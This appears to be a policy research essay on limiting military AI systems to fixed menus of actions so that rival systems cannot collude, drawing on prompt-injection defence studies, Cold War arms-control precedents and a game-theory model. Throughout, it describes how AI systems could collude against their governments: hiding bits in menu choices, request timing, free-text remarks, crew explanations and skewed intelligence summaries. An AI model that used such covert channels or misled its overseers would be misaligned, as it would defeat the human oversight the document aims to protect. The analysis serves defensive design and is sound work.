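Recent work on AI agents measures how much performance falls when one component can send another only simple types of data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent in two to protect it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or email. One part reads the untrusted text but cannot act on it. It can send only numbers, true-or-false values and items from fixed lists to the part that acts.

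For example, a shopping agent's reader turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how favourable and how relevant it is. A calendar agent's reader passes on only proposed meeting times, chosen from a list of slots. A bug-fixing agent's reader has to convey more. It gives the type of bug, the likely difficulty of fixing it, and the numbers of the files and lines that look suspicious.

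| Task | Success without restriction | Success with restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The restriction caused no measurable loss of competence in the first two tasks, where a few scores or times contain nearly everything the agent needs. Bug reports often explain the problem in ordinary language, which is hard to reduce to a form. Jacob and colleagues had to test several versions of the bug report form before settling on one, so the 45% already reflects considerable effort. The menu's designers need to know in advance what information the task requires.

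A follow-up, *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), lets the reader send short written hints instead. The reader sees everything the acting agent has done so far, so it can send only the new information the agent needs for its next step. On 232 bug-fixing tasks, the acting agent solved none without messages and 62.5% with hints of up to 100 characters. An unrestricted agent solved 61.2%. On a separate set of tasks that included office work and banking, an agent that had to plan mainly in advance solved 30.9%, compared with 62.9% for one that received hints of up to 200 characters.

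The hints recovered the lost performance but also reopened most of the covert channel. At eight bits per character, a 100-character hint can hold 800 bits, which would take 267 days to send through the 8-package menu, and the agent can receive a new hint at every step.

Neither design was meant to stop collusion. Prompt injection failed against every restricted agent that Jacob and colleagues tested, because a number cannot give an agent instructions in plain language. But if both components colluded against their owner, the two scores for each review could carry up to 6.9 bits, and a long enough whole number could encode any text. The experiments do help estimate how much competence agents lose when restricted to a menu, and they suggest that the loss depends heavily on whether a few standard answers cover what the task needs.

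### The nuclear war plans

American nuclear planners worked with a very short menu of attacks for years. From the early 1960s, the Single Integrated Operational Plan set out which weapons the United States would use against which targets. Planners prepared it in great detail because thousands of bombers and missiles had to reach their targets without destroying each other. A president could not easily improvise an attack outside the plan.

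The first version of the US nuclear war plan gave President Kennedy few options besides an enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. *SIOP-62: The Nuclear War Plan Briefing to President Kennedy* (1987), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, reproduces Kennedy's 1961 briefing. In it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned him that carrying out only part of the plan would involve grave risks. The administration soon added options, but they were still few and very large.

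President Nixon faced the same problem in 1969. In 1970 he asked publicly whether a president's only option should be to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians, knowing that the mass slaughter of Americans would follow. William Burr's *The Nixon Administration, the "Horror Strategy," and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (2005) describes the administration's efforts to find smaller options. One concern was that the Soviet Union might not believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. A menu of only extreme options can therefore weaken a country even if it never uses them, because a rival may doubt that it would choose one in response to a small attack.

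In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering planners to prepare a wider range of limited attacks. Critics worried that smaller options would make nuclear war seem more manageable and therefore more likely, and they doubted that a limited exchange would stay limited. These are reasons to keep some options off a menu even when those options would give a leader more control.

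The case is only a partial guide to AI systems, because human leaders made the choices and planners kept the list short because large attacks were hard to organise, not to prevent collusion. But it shows that a government may add options because it needs more competence, and that it may also want the extra communication those options allow. Under the 1974 memorandum, limited strikes were meant to show the enemy that the United States was determined to resist but also wanted to exercise restraint.

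## Could opposing sides in a conflict adopt and enforce such menus?

A government can shorten its own AI system's menu of actions without its rival's consent, just as President Nixon could add options to the American war plans without Moscow's permission. But it cannot shorten its rival's menu, and there is no authority equivalent to the FCC that could do so.

### What one government can do alone

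A government that restricts its own system limits what the system can send, but not what it can receive. With the 8-package menu, the system sends at most 3 bits a day, while an unrestricted rival still sends about 29 bits with every move.

Bargaining requires both systems to communicate, but they don't need equal capacity, because the one with more can draft the proposal. The rival could propose a complete division of the 30 contested regions in two moves, and the restricted system could accept or refuse with its next package. If each side moves once a day, this would take three days, compared with eleven if both systems were restricted.

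The rival would have to guess the restricted system's preferences, because sending a full ranking of the regions through the menu would take 36 days. To compensate, the rival could use nine unrestricted moves to propose eight complete divisions of the regions, and the restricted system could choose one with a single package.

Some collusion requires no visible reply. If the rival's system proposed that each system exaggerate the other country's weapons, the restricted system could comply in its private reports to its own officials, because the menu does not cover those reports.

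One advantage of acting alone is that the government can keep its menu secret. This makes the gaps between options harder to exploit, at least until the rival has seen enough moves to infer the options. Both sides lose that protection under an agreement that lets each check the other's menu.

### The adoption game

Both governments lose if their systems collude, so each has a selfish reason to restrict its own. But a restricted system makes somewhat worse decisions, which an enemy can exploit.

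Suppose collusion costs each government 10 points on average if neither restricts its system, 4 if one does and 1 if both do. Restricting costs a government 1 point in worse decisions. If only one side restricts, the more flexible side also gains g points at the other's expense. One government's payoffs are then:

| | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Government restricts | −2 | −5 − g |
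| Government does not restrict | −4 + g | −10 |

The result depends on g, the value of being the more flexible side:

- If g is below 2, each government does best to restrict whatever the other does, so mutual restriction is stable without a treaty.
- If g is between 2 and 5, a government wants to restrict only if its rival doesn't. One side ends up restricted, and each would prefer it to be the other.
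- If g is above 5, neither restricts. Both end up with −10, although they would have had −2 if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the governments.

These numbers assume that restricting one system blocks most collusion, but it may achieve much less if the rival system can do all the drafting. Suppose the loss from collusion is still 9 points when only one side restricts. A government then gains nothing by restricting first, but for any g up to 7 it will restrict if it is confident that its rival has done so too. Both governments would therefore restrict only if they trusted each other's menus.

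Governments can also punish cheating by dropping their own menus. With the original numbers and g = 6, a government that secretly widens its menu gets 2 points a round instead of −2 until its rival notices. After that, both get −10 a round. If the rival always notices, the agreement holds for any discount factor above 0.33. The threshold rises to 0.83 if the rival notices one breach in ten, and to 0.98 if it notices one in a hundred.

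All of this assumes that governments take the harm from collusion seriously. Nobody has observed AI systems on opposing sides of a war colluding, so a defence ministry might reasonably estimate the harm at 0.1 points instead of 10. It would then refuse to give up any of its AI system's competence, however well the agreement was designed.

### Leaks in carrying out and revising a menu

A coarse order still has to become a detailed operation. Normalisation can fix the details officials thought of in advance, but not the ones that come up later. Suppose a tanker breaks down during a patrol and the staff ask the AI system for a new refuelling schedule. If there are 16 workable schedules and the rival can tell them apart, the answer can carry another 4 bits. Asking a different program may not help if it runs on a copy of the same model, because the two copies might arrive at the same code independently.

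The system can also influence the people who carry out its orders. If it tells a captain that the enemy is probing for weakness, the captain may sail closer to the border than if it calls the patrol routine. The rival can see how close the ship comes, so the system could use its explanation to send a signal. Officials can withhold the explanation from the crew, but a crew that doesn't know the reason for a patrol will find it harder to adapt when something unexpected happens.

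A system could also leak information by requesting new options. If it asks for a two-ship patrol and officials add one, the rival eventually sees two ships. The timing can also carry 5.7 bits if the system can make one request in any week of the year and officials act on it immediately. Officials could save all requests for an annual review and write the new options themselves, but then a badly designed menu might stay in force for months.

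An AI system that helps write its own menu could hide a message in the choice of packages. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 packages from a list of 100, so the selection alone can hold 37 bits, more than enough to specify a complete division of the 30 regions. A government might still want the system's help, since it may know better than anyone which eight packages would be most useful. The rival's system would normally have to piece the menu together from months of moves, but if the two governments exchanged menus to build trust, it would get the whole message at once.

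People could write the menu without the AI system's help, or draw the final eight packages at random from a longer list of acceptable ones. A random draw removes the hidden message but may leave out a package the country badly needs. Officials could reject bad draws, as long as the AI system does not advise them on which ones are bad.

Emergencies create pressure to widen the menu, and the AI system may be able to influence whether officials think they are in one. A system that summarises intelligence can make an ordinary military exercise look like preparation for an attack. Officials therefore need to check other sources of information before they unlock more options, though in an air attack they may not have time.

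### What each side could check

Each government can see whether the other's moves fit an agreed menu. Suppose the menu allows orders of 0, 50 or 100 missiles. If satellites find 73 new ones, the buyer's rival has reason to suspect a breach. Rare breaches take longer to find. If one move in a hundred is off the menu, a rival that sees every move needs about 300 moves to have a 95% chance of catching a breach, which takes about ten months at one move a day.

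The menu is meant to bind the AI system, but even a clear breach, such as an off-menu launch of 73 missiles, doesn't show whether the system or a human commander chose the move. Verification is even harder when the breach is hidden. A state could follow the menu in every visible respect while its system chose the order in which ships left port, and that order could carry a message.

The program that passes the system's choice to officials might be very small, and inspectors could examine it. But they would also have to know that the government used that program every day and that no one was getting the system's advice by another route. This is harder to verify than a count of missile silos, because a government can change a software setting as soon as the inspectors leave.

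The two governments could instead notify each other of each move on a standard form. That would make it easier to check moves against the menu, but the forms would give the AI systems another channel for covert communication unless people filled them in.

### Forms and schedules that rivals have shared

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on standard forms for messages during the Cold War. In 1987 they established Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages required by arms control agreements. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Staff on both sides tested the line every two hours.

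The New START forms, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, restrict some fields much more than others. When a heavy bomber visited another part of the world for more than a day, its owner could give the destination as one of ten regions, such as East Asia or Oceania, which carries at most 3.3 bits. But the owner had to give the arrival time to the minute, which can carry 10.5 bits.

The numbered forms also had a space for free-text remarks. Another form was for any additional message about the treaty, and a separate rule covered information that fit no form. Diplomats had good reason to want these outlets, because they could not foresee everything they would need to explain. But two colluding AI systems could secretly communicate more through the remarks field alone than through all the choices on a short menu.

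Free text has been useful in a crisis. On September 11, 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's direct line to the Russian military was down. The State Department used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with 1995, when Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket. The warning never reached the radar operators, and President Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert.

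Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers reduce the risk of an accidental war, but acknowledge little public evidence of cause and effect. The centers are only a partial precedent for menus, because their forms standardised how governments described their moves without limiting the moves themselves, and were meant to share more information with the other side.

Russia and the United States stopped exchanging the forms during the war in Ukraine. According to the U.S. State Department (2025), Russia stopped sending any New START data or notifications on February 28, 2023. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping that Russia would resume. Both sides continued to announce ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires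 As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

A closer precedent for fixed schedules is the Vienna Document, a set of rules on military exercises for states in Europe, North America and Central Asia. States must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops and invite observers if it reaches 13,000, according to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the western front*. The rules also limit the exercises themselves, allowing each state only one with more than 40,000 troops in any three calendar years, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

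Russia found ways around these rules. It said its Kavkaz-2008 exercise would involve 8,000 troops, but official Russian sources later put the number at 15,000. For Kavkaz-2016 it announced 12,500, just below the threshold for observers, and afterwards gave a figure many times higher. *Zapad-2017*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Russia routinely denied that several exercises were parts of one plan, so that each could stay under the limit. A state could evade a menu in the same way, by combining several permitted packages into an operation that the menu was supposed to exclude.

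The Vienna Document also exempts "snap" exercises, which commanders hold without warning their own troops in advance, from the requirement to give other countries 42 days' notice. Armies have a legitimate need to test their readiness, but this exemption lets a state avoid giving notice by calling an exercise a surprise. An emergency clause in a menu agreement would similarly tempt each side to claim an emergency to get around the menu.

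These agreements still made many military movements more predictable for years, and the Vienna Document exposed Russia's false numbers to public criticism. But they depended on things other countries could count, such as troops and missiles, and the actions on an AI system's private menu are much harder to count.

### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

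The announcement does not limit what AI systems may do. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two leaders went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a November 2024 understanding in which Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions (Brookings, 2025). Neither government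 has explained how the new understanding will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Human approval limits AI systems, but it does little to restrict covert communication. An official who approves a system's order for 73 missiles also passes on any signal hidden in the number 73. To remove the signal, the official would have to round the order or choose from the menu without the system's advice.

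To stop AI systems from bargaining through the incident channel, governments could have people write the messages, or could use short forms with no space for remarks. However, the 2001 alert shows what a rigid form might prevent someone from saying.

A negotiated agreement on menus seems a long way off. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that dialogue between the two countries should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms control negotiation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes that experts from both governments discuss AI in nuclear operations. Such talks could at least establish which decisions each side reserves for people.

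Fewer than half the countries at a 2026 summit on military AI signed its non-binding commitment, and the United States and China both declined, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. If those governments won't make even a non-binding commitment, they are unlikely to let each other inspect the menus of actions they give their defence systems.

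### Slow decisions and fast ones

The case for unilateral restriction is strongest where decisions are slow. A government that buys missiles once a month or reviews sanctions every quarter has time for officials to write options, round quantities and check each action before it goes out. If the options cover the likely needs, g can be low enough in the adoption game that restricting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The government doesn't have to trust or inspect the rival, and it can drop the menu if the restriction proves more harmful than expected.

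Critics could reply that these menus would cover the wrong decisions. A government that restricts its missile orders but not its air patrols leaves a much faster channel open if its AI system and its rival's are colluding. It would have to restrict every slow decision the rival can see, and keep the system making those decisions separate from any system that acts quickly.

Competition is likely to push militaries to loosen a menu in fast-moving domains such as air defence. CNAS (2021) notes that militaries pursue new technologies partly because they do not want to field inferior forces, and an air-defence system that has to wait for a daily release is inferior to one that doesn't. A commander who has just lost aircraft will ask for more options, and each addition may look harmless.

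Governments have some reason to resist this. China-US Focus warns that AI could speed up fighting until human commanders lose control of it and an isolated incident turns into a wider confrontation. Both sides might accept slower systems to avoid that. But in a battle, the side that waits may be destroyed before it learns whether the other side waited too, which makes g very large.

Decisions that are slow today can also become fast. A monthly arms order is slow because factories and procurement offices take months to respond. If one country's AI systems cut that to a few days, its rival would face the same pressure over missile purchases that it already faces in air defence.
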